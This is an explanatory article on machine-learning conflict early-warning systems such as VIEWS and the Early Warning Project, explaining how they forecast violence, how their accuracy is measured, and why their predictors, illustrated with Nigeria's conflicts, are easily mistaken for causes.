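# Machine learning conflict early warning and the risk of misattributed causes

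## How conflict forecasting systems work

A conflict early-warning system is an organised, regularly updated assessment of where violence is likely, meant to prompt action before it occurs. Its readers are mostly foreign ministries, UN bodies and aid agencies, which have to decide months ahead where to send mediators, money and food. They have many conflicts to consider. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most in any year since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths.

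Many of these systems are now statistical. A computer program finds patterns linking records of past violence to facts about each place, then uses the latest facts to estimate the probability of violence, or the expected number of deaths or incidents, in each country or district. This method doesn't require knowing why people in those places fight.

### One forecast from start to finish

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University jointly run VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, and publish its code and forecasts. Each month they issue forecasts for each of the next 36 months. According to Uppsala University's *VIEWS*, these cover every country and, for Africa and the Middle East, also a grid of cells half a degree wide, or about 55 km at the equator. The team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes the method in detail. The team has since revised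 the model, but the main steps are the same.

Conflict forecasting systems use event data, which are records of individual violent incidents with their date, place, actors and deaths. Researchers compile these records mostly from news and local reports. VIEWS relies mainly on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose coders sort organised violence into three types. State-based conflict is fighting over government or territory in which at least one side is a government. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised armed groups, none of them a government. One-sided violence is the deliberate use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group. VIEWS forecast all three types between 2018 and 2021, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the current model covers only state-based conflict.

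The team adds up the deaths in each country and each grid cell for every calendar month. Each total is a label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Between 1990 and 2020, the label was zero for 87.5% of country-months and 99.6% of cell-months. The 8,700 country-months with state-based conflict had a median of 28 deaths and a mean of 173, and 87 of them had more than 2,500 deaths each.

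The model computes its forecast from measured quantities called input variables. Every country model in the 2022 version contained the same five: the previous month's deaths, population size, and three measures of how long ago each type of violence last killed at least five people in a month. Those three measures decline over time according to the formula e^(−t/α), where t is the number of months since that violence and α sets the rate of decline. If α is 12, the measure is 1 in a month with at least five deaths, 0.37 a year later and 0.14 after two years.

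The team built larger sets of variables around that core. One has 28 variables on past violence in the same place and nearby. Another has about 60, many of them on political institutions, and a third has about 40, including refugee numbers, military spending and fertility. For a fourth set, an algorithm sorted 3.5 million newspaper articles into 15 topics. The grid-cell models can also use geography, such as the distance to a border, a capital or a diamond deposit. One of these models combines a drought index with the local growing season, dependence on farming, and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power.

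Fitting a model means searching past data for combinations of inputs that were associated with many or few deaths. The 2022 version tested 48 country models, each pairing one set of inputs with one algorithm. Most of the algorithms build decision trees. A tree sorts past cases by yes-or-no questions (did anyone die in fighting last month? does the country have more than 20 million people?), and its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of past cases with the same answers. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees, each built from a random portion of the data. Because many cases have no deaths, some models work in two steps. One part estimates the chance of any deaths, another estimates how many people would die if there were any, and the forecast is the product of the two. For example, a 10% chance of fighting that would kill 200 people gives a forecast of 20 deaths.

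A flexible model can reproduce its training years almost perfectly and still fail on the next one, so the team tests on later years. In 2022 they fitted the models to data from 1990–2012 and forecast 2013–2016. They compared those forecasts with the recorded deaths to set each model's weight in a combined forecast, or ensemble. They then refitted the models on 1990–2016, kept the weights fixed, forecast 2017–2020, and scored the result.

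Live forecasts work the same way, except that the outcomes are not yet known. The January 2025 forecasts used data up to December 2024 and ran to December 2027. For each place and month, users get the expected number of battle-related deaths and the probability that deaths will reach a threshold. The threshold is 25 deaths for a country and one for a grid cell.

At the end of 2025, PRIO (2025) released its forecasts of battle deaths by country for 2026. The five highest were 28,300 in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine/Israel, 4,300 in Sudan, 2,000 in Pakistan and 1,900 in Nigeria. Burkina Faso was tenth with 1,200. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month but was still well below the roughly 7,200 deaths that UCDP had already recorded there in 2025. Håvard Hegre, who leads the team, called the forecasts "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties". Each figure is an average over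 many possible outcomes for the year, so it can hide a small chance of far more deaths, which a relief planner would want to know about. PRIO gives the example of a place where ten deaths are expected next month on average, but where there is a small chance of 1,000.

News Express' *Nigeria's 2025 conflict deaths surpass Middle East war zones* reported 11,968 conflict deaths in the country in 2025, a count from ACLED, another organisation that records conflict events. The VIEWS forecast for Nigeria is about a sixth of that, but it leaves out one-sided attacks on villagers and fighting between communities, which make up a good deal of the country's violence. ACLED also uses broader criteria for deciding what to record. The gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that VIEWS expected Nigerian violence to fall by five-sixths.

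### Onset, mass killing and rare events

Conflict onset is the start of violence where there was none, or of a new episode. It is harder to forecast than the continuation of violence, since most months with deaths follow other months with deaths. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a conflict trap, in which countries go through repeated cycles of violence, making conflict history an extremely powerful predictor. The paper uses the term "hard problem" for forecasting outbreaks in countries with no recent violence. Prevention could achieve most in those countries, but conflict history is least useful for forecasting there.

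Mass killing is a separate category from state-based conflict. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, defines it as deliberate action by armed groups that kills at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians, targeted as part of a group, in a country within 12 months. Battles between armies can kill many soldiers without meeting this definition. UCDP classes the 1994 Rwandan genocide, with close to 500,000 recorded deaths in a few weeks, as one-sided violence, so even a perfect forecast of state-based deaths would have excluded it.

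New mass killings are rare, and a risk ranking can obscure that. The base rate is how often the forecast event occurs among all the cases considered. When it is low, even the places near the top of a ranking will probably not experience the event. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that the museum's project had ranked India fourth among 168 countries, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026. Despite the high ranking, the odds were about twelve to one against a new mass killing there in that period.

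### False alarms and misses

Low base rates also make the most obvious measure of a forecaster, the percentage of correct forecasts, misleading. One rare form of conflict is communal violence, which is fighting between non-state groups organised along a shared identity, such as farming and herding communities. In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) divided West Africa into grid cells and three-month periods and found communal violence in roughly 3% of the resulting observations.

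If violence is about to break out in 30 of 1,000 cells, a forecast of peace everywhere is right for 970 of them, or 97%. A model that flags 50 cells, 20 of which turn violent, raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 outbreaks, so it is right for 960 cells, or 96%. The model is more useful because it predicts 20 of the outbreaks, but it scores lower on accuracy.

Forecasters therefore prefer to use precision and recall. Precision is the share of warnings that came true, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Recall is the share of outbreaks that had a warning, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. Neither measure includes the 940 quiet cells that nobody flagged.

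A model outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it becomes a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more outbreaks but raises more false alarms, so recall (the share of outbreaks caught) rises and precision (the share of warnings that prove correct) usually falls. A precision-recall curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve summarizes it in one number. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about the base rate. That rate was around 6% in the 2020 periods on which Mittermaier and Gottwick tested their model, so a score of 0.4 there would have been far better than chance.

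The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which no statistic can settle. An aid agency that stocks a warehouse after a false alarm wastes some money, but if it stocks nothing and fighting comes, people go hungry. A government deciding whether to send soldiers has to weigh different harms, since soldiers in a quiet district can cause trouble themselves. Because current forecasts are so uncertain, Mittermaier and Gottwick advise reading them as risk assessments rather than concrete predictions.

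### The main systems and their users

VIEWS has the broadest documented use. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has been working with the VIEWS team on a fund that would release money before a food crisis, with conflict forecasts among its triggers. The fund had not opened as of February 2026. The forecasts are also on the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange, where the team counted more than 5,500 downloads in 2025. The team says it rarely learns what users do with the forecasts because of political sensitivities, which makes it hard to trace a particular decision to a forecast.

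ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts numbers of incidents rather than deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system updates its forecasts weekly for every province of every country and covers the next six four-week periods, with separate forecasts for battles, for explosions and other remote violence, and for violence against civilians. The Dutch foreign ministry relies on ACLED's data and forecasting platform to monitor conflict, according to ACLED's *Our impact*. The Danish Refugee Council also has access to the forecasting tools, and ACLED's *Helping Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* describes how the council feeds ACLED's event data into its own displacement model.

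Mueller, Rauh and their colleagues developed ConflictForecast, which concentrates on the hard problem of predicting outbreaks. It combines data on past violence with the topics of more than six million news documents to estimate the risk of an outbreak over the next three and twelve months in more than 170 countries. It also forecasts the intensity of violence where fighting has already begun. GESDA's *Christopher Rauh* (2025) lists projects by Rauh for the British and German foreign ministries and the International Monetary Fund.

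The Early Warning Project updates less often. Once a year, it ranks more than 160 countries by the likelihood of a new mass killing and treats the top 30 as high-risk. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan top the 2025–26 list, and Nigeria is eighth. A US law, the Global Fragility Act of 2019, includes the ranking among the indicators a president may use to choose priority countries. The project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the results as a starting point for further analysis.

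### Predictors and causes

A ministry can use a place's high rank to decide where to look, but the rank does not identify the drivers of violence there, meaning the factors that would change the amount of violence if they changed. Many good predictors are only proxies that correlate with something else that causes violence.

Both CAST and the Early Warning Project use infant mortality as a predictor, and ACLED says that in CAST it is a proxy for a province's level of development. Infant mortality tends to be higher where there is poverty, poor clinics and weak local government, some of which may well contribute to conflict, but it is not thought to cause fighting itself. A successful vaccination campaign would eventually lower the infant mortality figure in the model, and perhaps the forecast risk, even if nothing had changed between the people fighting.

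Real causes of conflict can also be poor predictors of it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of commodity prices, which are central to economists' work on what causes conflict but add little to forecasts of outbreaks.

A forecast can help officials stock food in the right town even if they don't know why fighting is likely there, but they need to know the cause if they want to remove it. Suppose a model assigns high risk to dry districts and officials conclude that drought is driving the fighting. If quarrels there turn into killings because the districts lack police and courts, new wells will not stop the killings. A well on contested ground could even give two communities another reason to fight. Similarly, if officials blame religion when gangs are raiding villages for ransom, posting guards at churches and mosques would do little to protect the villages. Techniques such as SHAP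 can estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, but an input can contribute to the prediction without causing the violence.

### Violence in Nigeria

Nigeria has several conflicts, with different fighters and stakes. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a New York organisation that works to prevent atrocities, describes the situation in mid-November 2026 in its briefing *Nigeria* (2026).

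In the north-east, the Islamist group Boko Haram has been fighting since 2009 to establish an Islamic state. Tens of thousands of people have died and more than two million have fled their homes. A splinter group, Islamic State West Africa Province, fights both the army and Boko Haram. A reported ceasefire between the government and Boko Haram has held since about June 2026, but the splinter group is not part of it and continues to attack around Lake Chad.

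In the north-west the main threat comes from armed gangs, whom Nigerians call bandits. They kidnap for ransom, steal cattle, kill villagers and occupy large areas of farmland. The Centre considers their motives largely criminal. Many of the gangs grew out of older quarrels between herders and farmers, and banditry is often hard to distinguish from those quarrels. In Kebbi State attacks have shifted from such local disputes towards organised banditry and kidnapping. Attacks there reportedly killed at least 33 people in the second half of August 2026.

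The Middle Belt is the band of states across the centre of Nigeria. Attacks on farming villages there, especially in Plateau and Benue states, have intensified since 2025 and stayed severe throughout 2026. The farmers are mostly Christian, and the herders are mostly Muslim and ethnically Fulani.

There are three main explanations for the Middle Belt killings. One is that climate change and spreading desert in the north have pushed herders south into farming country. Another is that population growth and the expansion of farms have left less grazing land and led to more disputes over who may use it. The third is that the attackers choose their victims because they are Christian. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect combines the first two and adds that the tensions often overlap with ethnic and religious divisions. It also attributes part of the pressure on the Middle Belt to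 Boko Haram's insurgency in the north-east, which has driven herders south.

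## The case for forecasting without explaining

An aid agency deciding how much food to store in Benue State needs to know how likely an attack is and roughly where it would happen. It doesn't have to choose among the three explanations for the killings there, because survivors will flee and need food whatever the attackers' reasons. Some forecasters think a warning system should only make these predictions and leave the causes to other researchers.

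### Decisions that need only a prediction

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) makes the general argument with two decisions about rain. A policymaker who is considering paying for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

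In their notation, Y is the outcome (rain), X₀ is the decision, and π is the payoff, which depends on both. A change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. An umbrella is more useful in heavy rain, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y, the rain. The second term is the benefit from changing the rain, and calculating it requires an estimate of cause and effect. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so their second term is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero.

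Moving a ministry's analysts from one country desk to another depends almost entirely on forecasting where conflict will occur, since the move has little effect on the conflict itself. Storing food is close to this, although armed groups sometimes loot aid, so a warehouse can affect the fighting around it. Paying for mediation between herders and farmers depends more on the effect of the action, since it is worth little unless it reduces the killing. Sending soldiers depends on both the forecast and how the soldiers affect the violence.

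Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. From 3,305 variables, mostly built from past insurance claims, they predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, without needing to know what those patients would die of. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They estimated that giving that tenth's operations to lower-risk patients who also qualified would avoid about 10,500 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

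### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

The Holocaust museum's Early Warning Project applies the same idea to massacres in its annual ranking. Its threshold is 1,000 civilian deaths in a year, counting only victims targeted as members of a group. The group can be defined by ethnicity, religion, politics, class or profession, or by living in a particular village or region. If an armed group killed 1,000 farmers in Plateau State in a year, the deaths could count whether the killers targeted them as Christians or as residents of particular villages. The project doesn't specifically forecast genocide, because the legal definition of genocide depends on what the perpetrators intended.

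*Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (Early Warning Project, 2024) estimates the probability that a new mass killing will begin in a country within two years. It reports that Nigeria already had two in progress, one by the state and one by a non-state group. Nigeria's estimate therefore refers to another mass killing, with a new perpetrator or a new group of victims, and could stay the same while the existing killings got much worse.

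The model uses more than 30 variables and records of mass killings since 1960. The project accepts only public data that cover nearly every country, go back at least to 1960 and come out regularly. This rules out some plausible predictors, such as dangerous speech. It also delays the forecasts. The 2024–25 assessment used 2023 data and came out in December 2024, when almost half of the forecast period was over.

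The method is logistic regression with an "elastic-net" penalty. It gives each variable a weight, multiplies each country's values by those weights, and adds the results and a constant to get a score z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability. A score of −4.1 gives a risk of 1.6%, which was the average two-year estimate in the 2024–25 assessment. If, with invented weights, a recent coup attempt and a past mass killing each added 0.7 to that score, the coup attempt alone would raise the risk to 3.2%, and the two together would raise it to 6.3%.

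Ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit the past. That is risky here, because only one or two new mass killings begin in an average year, and with 30 variables some will match the past by luck. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two estimated weights, 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. The second is so uncertain that using it unchanged mostly adds noise. A forecaster would do better to shrink it, perhaps to zero, even though this biases the estimate.

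Regularization does this shrinking automatically. The program looks for the weights that minimise

misfit to past data + λ × size of the weights

where λ is the price of using large weights. There are two common ways to measure size. Adding up the absolute values of the weights pushes weak ones to exactly zero, which drops those variables from the model. Adding up their squares shrinks all the weights but rarely removes any. An elastic net uses a mixture of both. To choose λ, analysts usually split the past data into parts, fit the model on all but one part using several values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the part they left out.

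The resulting weights are useful for forecasting but hard to interpret. A variable can get a weight of zero because another variable carries much the same information, even if the dropped variable is the real cause. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned for prediction offer few guarantees about the weights.

### A disclaimer and a list of factors

The Early Warning Project says its model is "not causal" and that acting on its risk factors wouldn't necessarily prevent atrocities. It gives the example of the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets individuals bring complaints against their government to a UN committee. Countries that have not accepted the protocol have a higher estimated risk of mass killing, but persuading a government to ratify it might not save anyone. Governments that refuse outside scrutiny may differ from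 others in many ways, and not ratifying may be a proxy for some of those differences.

The same caution applies to the disputed causes of violence in Nigeria. The Early Warning Project's published variable list for 2025–26 includes freedom of religion, ethnic diversity and the share of the population that faces discrimination. Freedom of religion is a national score, so it can't show whether gunmen in one district choose their victims by faith. Because the list has no measure of rainfall, temperature, drought, grazing land or land rights, Nigeria's high rank is no evidence for or against climate or land as a cause.

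The country entries are easier to misread. For each country discussed, the project's staff name the factors "accounting most" for the estimate. For Chad, these are a coup in the past five years, political killings that top leaders approve or incite, a history of mass killing, and high infant mortality. The staff mean that these inputs raised the computed score. But this list ends a paragraph about Chad's repression, refugees and fighting between herders and farmers, so a hurried reader could easily take it as a list of causes.

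Other entries show why that would be a mistake. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th in a year, mainly because the project had newly recorded a mass killing that began five years earlier, in 2019, and because a separate dataset showed that the country now banned some political parties. South Sudan went from 86th to 18th although its data had hardly changed, and the project attributes the jump to minor changes in the model. Its entry still lists the factors behind the new estimate, including infant mortality and a ban on some parties. The main factor behind Venezuela's fairly low rank is its location in the Americas.

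The project's website also lets users change a country's data and see a new risk estimate. Bangladesh ranked 13th for 2024–25, with a risk of 4.9%. Entering systematic political killings approved by top leaders raises it to 6th, with a risk of 8%. This is a sensible way to update a forecast with news that isn't yet in the data. But it looks like an experiment on Bangladesh, and a user could also enter a ratified protocol, see the estimate fall, and conclude that ratification would reduce the risk.

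### Significant causes that predict badly

Researchers who study the causes of war have often relied on statistical significance. A relationship is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as strong. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared each variable's significance with its predictive power in two of the most influential models of civil war. They found that significance, which policy advice was usually based on, could be a very misleading guide to what matters for the onset of war.

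A statistically significant risk factor can still be a poor predictor of war. Suppose a certain condition doubles a country's yearly risk of civil war from 1% to 2%. There would be about 35 new wars in 3,500 country-years without the condition and about 70 in 3,500 with it. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the result would be highly significant. But a forecaster who issued a warning wherever the condition was present would be right about 70 times and raise about 3,430 false alarms.

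A well-known civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin also predicted poorly, although many of its variables are statistically significant. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013) reports the model's results on cases that weren't used to fit it. With a warning threshold of 50%, the model caught two of 33 civil war onsets and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, it caught 18 but raised 244 false alarms, so about 7% of its warnings were right.

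These results are a good reason not to assume that a list of known causes will make a good warning system, but a weaker reason to give up on causes. In the invented example, the condition doubles the risk of war, so removing it would prevent half of the wars in the countries that have it. Ward and colleagues themselves want researchers to use prediction to test theories, so that the field can get beyond broad statements about national income and population.

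### Forecasting from recent violence alone

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, would go further and leave most explanatory variables out of short-term forecasts. They defend autoregressive models, which predict a quantity from its own recent past. In the simplest version,

y_t = ρy_(t−1) + ε_t

where y_t is the level of violence this month, y_(t−1) is last month's level, ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and ε_t is a random shock. If ρ is 0.8 and violence stands at 10 this month, the forecast is 8 for next month and 6.4 for the month after.

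The argument for forecasting without explaining is mostly about timing. An attack provokes a reprisal, and armed groups then need weeks to resupply before they can attack again, so violence comes in bursts that often last two to five months. National income, the type of government and ethnic make-up may help to explain why Nigeria has more violence than Ghana, but they barely change between a quiet month in Nigeria and a terrible one. The death toll does change over such short periods, as it did when Boko Haram escalated its attacks in 2014 and 2015.

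The test used UCDP's monthly death counts for about 50 countries with a lot of recorded violence. Three random forests, refitted each year, forecast deaths one month ahead from 2018 to 2024. The first used only past violence, measured as deaths in each of the last six months and the total for the previous year. The second added income per person, type of government, population and ethnic diversity. The third was meant to use structural variables alone.

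The model with only past violence had an average error of 0.572 on a logarithmic scale of deaths. Adding the structural variables reduced the error to 0.571, a 0.2% improvement that was not statistically significant. The structural model had an error of 0.742, about 30% higher than the model with only past violence. Forecasts three and six months ahead gave similar results.

But the structural model also used conflict history, in the form of deaths over the previous year, and relied on that variable more than on any other. A model using only income, government, population and ethnic diversity would probably have done even worse.

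The test may have been too easy, because annual income figures are unlikely to predict next month's deaths. Chadefaux and Schincariol accept that more detailed data might do better. Mittermaier and Gottwick used more detailed data, including soil moisture, lost farmland and surveys of trust in traditional leaders, to forecast communal violence in West Africa. Both environmental and governance variables improved the forecasts when the model left out conflict history. When the model included it, these variables made no real difference, and rerunning the same model often changed the score more than switching variables did.

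The evidence on climate is less uniform. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) presents a newer model that forecasts up to a year ahead. There too, the persistence and spread of recent violence mattered most and slow-moving variables added little, but measures of climate stress were important in some regions. Even if accuracy were the only goal, forecasters should not always leave such variables out.

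Chadefaux and Schincariol also make an ethical argument, which they call "epistemic modesty". A model built on regime type or ethnic make-up tends to imply a theory of who is dangerous, and officials could use it to justify intervening against a population they regard as violent. A model based on recent deaths implies no such theory. They also think it gives governments and armed groups less to manipulate, although they admit that fighters who expect a forecast to trigger intervention might stage attacks or suppress reports of them.

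They are less cautious in explaining their own results. They say that internal feedback drives conflict and slow-changing conditions do not, but comparing forecasting errors can't establish that causal claim. Past violence can also be a proxy for other causes. Suppose an unresolved dispute over a river bank leads to killings between two communities in March and again in April. The March deaths would predict the April deaths even if revenge played no part, because the dispute caused both. Mittermaier and Gottwick make a similar point when they say that past violence already reflects the effects of environment and governance, so including those variables in the model adds little new information.

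### What this view gives up

A forecast made this way does not help officials choose a remedy. If a model based on recent deaths gives a district in Benue a high risk, an official can infer only that the district has been violent lately. The official still has to choose among wells, grazing reserves, police posts and guards for churches, and that choice depends on the causal term in Kleinberg and colleagues' equation. The Early Warning Project addresses this by using its ranking to choose countries for closer study, and has sent researchers to write detailed assessments of places such as Mali, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. This arrangement is reasonable as long as somebody does the detailed assessments, which are slow and expensive.

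The other weakness is in forecasting violence without precedent. Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, and they say their findings may not apply to the outbreak of conflict in a peaceful country. Their models also do badly when conditions change abruptly, such as when a state collapses. Models that use more kinds of data can at least distinguish between quiet countries by risk. The Wire reported that, in the latest mass-killing assessment, India had the highest risk of any country without large-scale violence already under way. Chadefaux and Schincariol suggest handling such cases with hybrid models that use recent violence for the short-term forecast and structural variables for slower changes in risk.

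## The case for building causes into the forecast

A risk score alone doesn't give people who want to prevent violence anything to act on. The Early Warning Project ranks countries first and looks into the reasons afterwards, which works for a list of 30 countries a year. This approach works less well for systems that issue new forecasts every week or month for thousands of provinces or grid cells, because nobody has the staff to investigate them all.

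Correlations can also stop holding when conditions change. Suppose herders reach a farming district every dry season and killings follow. A model fitted to those years will associate low rainfall with killings. If insurgents then close the herders' route, the herders will go to another district and the killings will happen there. A model with only rainfall data will keep predicting killings in the first district, while one that tracks the herders' movements will not. Including recent deaths in the model is a good idea because they would correct the error within months, but only after people had died in the second district.

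So far, measuring the conditions that produce violence hasn't solved the problem of forecasting for a district like that one, which has no conflict history. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* tested several machine learning methods on Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local data. The models used two decades of detailed violence records and hundreds of annual risk factors to forecast one year ahead. They reliably found the persistent hot spots, and socio-economic data could largely replace the violence records. But they predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly, and the paper concludes that even this best case falls short of a workable early-warning system.

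Annual figures may change too slowly to show when a dispute is about to turn violent. A theory about how disputes escalate, tested on daily event data, might do better.

### A model built on theories of escalation

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) tried building causes into the forecast. Theories of state repression and local violence had forecast badly, as had the civil war models that Ward and colleagues tested, and some researchers concluded that the supposed causes might not be causes. A 2000 paper that Blair and Sambanis quote described causal theories that fail to forecast as of "dubious validity and marginal value".

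Blair and Sambanis used what they call procedural variables, which describe how a government and its opponents escalate or calm a dispute. In theories of escalation, a government may meet a demand with a concession or with arrests, and each side may answer force with heavier force. The data came from ICEWS, a dataset with more than 300 categories of events between pairs of actors, ranging from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. Most forecasters who used ICEWS had merged these categories into broad indices, such as hostile and cooperative acts. Blair and Sambanis instead built a small model from escalation theory and compared it with four models built more mechanically and with models based on countries' structural characteristics.

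They measured performance with the ROC curve, which plots the share of war onsets a model correctly flags against the share of peaceful cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen onset gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen peaceful case. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two onsets get scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and four peaceful cases get 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first onset outranks all four peaceful cases and the second outranks two, so the model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly and has an area of 0.75.

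The basic escalation model scored 0.82 for one-month forecasts and 0.85 for six-month forecasts, and other versions reached 0.92. Blair and Sambanis reported that the basic model consistently beat the alternatives, sometimes dramatically, and concluded that process can substitute for structure over short periods.

These scores can make a model look better than it is, because wars are rare. A model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 might catch about 73% of onsets while flagging 20% of peaceful cases. With 10 onsets in 1,000 cases, it would give about seven correct warnings and 198 false alarms.

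### The dispute over the results

In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) re-examined Blair and Sambanis's work and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected mainly to how Blair and Sambanis drew the ROC curves. An empirical curve, drawn directly from the data, rises in steps, which are large when there are few onsets. Blair and Sambanis had replaced the steps with a smooth curve of an assumed mathematical shape. With the empirical curves that most of the field uses, several of the mechanical models beat the escalation model.

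Beger and colleagues found other mistakes too. Two of the structural alternatives were set up incorrectly, so the comparison with them was unreliable. Blair and Sambanis had also published a list of the 30 countries at highest risk and checked their forecasts against the first half of 2016. For that check they counted countries with an ongoing civil war, which is much easier to predict than a new one, when they should have counted only countries where a civil war began.

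Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, argued that their critics' conclusions all depended on a subjective choice about smoothing. They ran further tests with a range of performance measures and reported that their model did as well as or better than the less theoretical ones. This claim is weaker than their original one because it allows for ties.

The empirical curve seems safer because it doesn't require an assumption about the curve's shape. But if the models' ranking depends on how the curve is drawn, the differences between them are probably small. The exchange therefore gives little reason to think that theory makes short-term forecasts much better or much worse. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Beger and colleagues accept that theory can be important and recommend using prediction to test it, while Blair and Sambanis call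 the value of theory a hypothesis to test.

Even if the escalation model had clearly won, the result would have been little evidence about climate, land or religion as causes. Its theory concerns how governments and their opponents react to each other, and its inputs are their recent actions. Those inputs are fairly similar to the recent deaths that Chadefaux and Schincariol prefer. Both kinds of model can warn that a dispute is getting worse without identifying what it is about.

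### The Water, Peace and Security tool

One early-warning system focuses on a disputed cause. The Dutch foreign ministry and six organisations founded the Water, Peace and Security partnership in 2018, according to the World Resources Institute's *Water, Peace & Security Partnership*. The water institute IHE Delft leads the six, which include the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. The partnership's Global Early Warning Tool covers Africa, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia.

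Water, Peace and Security uses two models. One is a random forest that predicts whether a region will have at least 10 conflict deaths over the next 12 months. The team tested more than 80 indicators of water, population, the economy and other conditions, and kept those most useful for prediction. The other model, a type of neural network called an LSTM, estimates how many deadly incidents each province will have over the next two months. It processes a series of figures in order and is trained to retain selected information from earlier ones. Its inputs include four years of monthly conflict events and rainfall-index values, along with population and the value of rain-fed farming. In tests, its average error was 44% smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the last observed figure.

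The partnership's best-known accuracy figure is 86%, the share of conflicts its 12-month model caught in a test on past data. The model caught more than nine in ten ongoing conflicts but only six in ten emerging ones. Fewer than 1% of its warnings about ongoing conflicts were false, compared with about 80% of its warnings about emerging ones. For every ten new conflicts, it would catch six and raise about 24 false alarms. The team chose to accept these false alarms, just as medical screening flags every worrying case for a closer look. The tool still has the same difficulty with emerging conflicts as systems that don't focus on water.

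The 86% figure is also old. The methodology page gives January to June 2018 as the test period, but the partnership was still using the figure in 2025. The World Resources Institute writes that the tool "has captured" 86% of future conflicts "so far", which makes the figure sound like a record of live forecasts.

The water data seem to have contributed little. The World Resources Institute's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict*, the technical note on the original model, reports that water variables were correlated with conflict but not significant in the model's decisions. It adds that this result depends on how conflict is defined, for example whether the threshold is lower than 10 deaths.

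Linke, Witmer and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Weather Variability and Conflict Forecasts*, got a similar result from a different kind of data. They used a 2014 survey in Kenya to predict the conflict that 1,400 people in the same places reported in 2018. They expected weather and vegetation data to improve a model with 29 other variables, because so many Kenyans depend on farming. The extra data didn't help, and models with only environmental data fitted worst. Both results weaken the claim that a forecast needs water data to be accurate, but neither rules out an effect of water on conflict, since real causes can be poor predictors.

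### How the tool presents water to its users

The partnership's methodology page states that the tool is not meant to show causal relationships, and that the team does "not know or claim that water shocks drive conflict". The tool highlights droughts and heavy rains because its users are interested in water projects, and because these shocks help show where people need to adapt.

Its publicity has been less careful. At the launch in December 2019, the World Resources Institute announced a significant risk of "water-related conflict" in parts of several countries, including Mali and Nigeria, although the model predicts violence of any kind. HCSS's *WPS Global Early Warning Tool March 2021 Quarterly Update* (2021), from a Dutch security institute in the partnership, says the tool forecasts 86% of conflict by "leveraging water data", although the water variables had made little difference to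 the model. It then reports forecasts of emerging and ongoing conflict across much of Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria.

The regular bulletins also encourage a causal reading. Water, Peace and Security's *WPS Global Early Warning Tool April 2025 Quarterly Analysis* (2025) lists "places to watch". Staff select these places because the model predicts violence there and because they have some link to water problems, so every forecast on the list comes with a story about water. The entry for Somalia, for instance, describes drought and hunger and then forecasts continued conflict, without showing how much, if anything, the drought contributed to the forecast.

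The bulletin's entry for India and Pakistan presents a water dispute beside a forecast of more violence in Kashmir, but the dispute was a result of earlier violence. India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between the two countries after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir.

The partnership's best defence is that the global forecast is only a first step, after which its regional teams can verify or disprove it and study what is happening locally. The same bulletin describes clashes near Lake Turkana, on the border between Kenya and Ethiopia, which began in February 2025 when Kenyan militia killed two Ethiopian fishermen. At least 30 people died. The partnership runs talks between communities there, and for that work, knowing who killed whom and which grazing land the communities dispute is more useful than a rainfall index.

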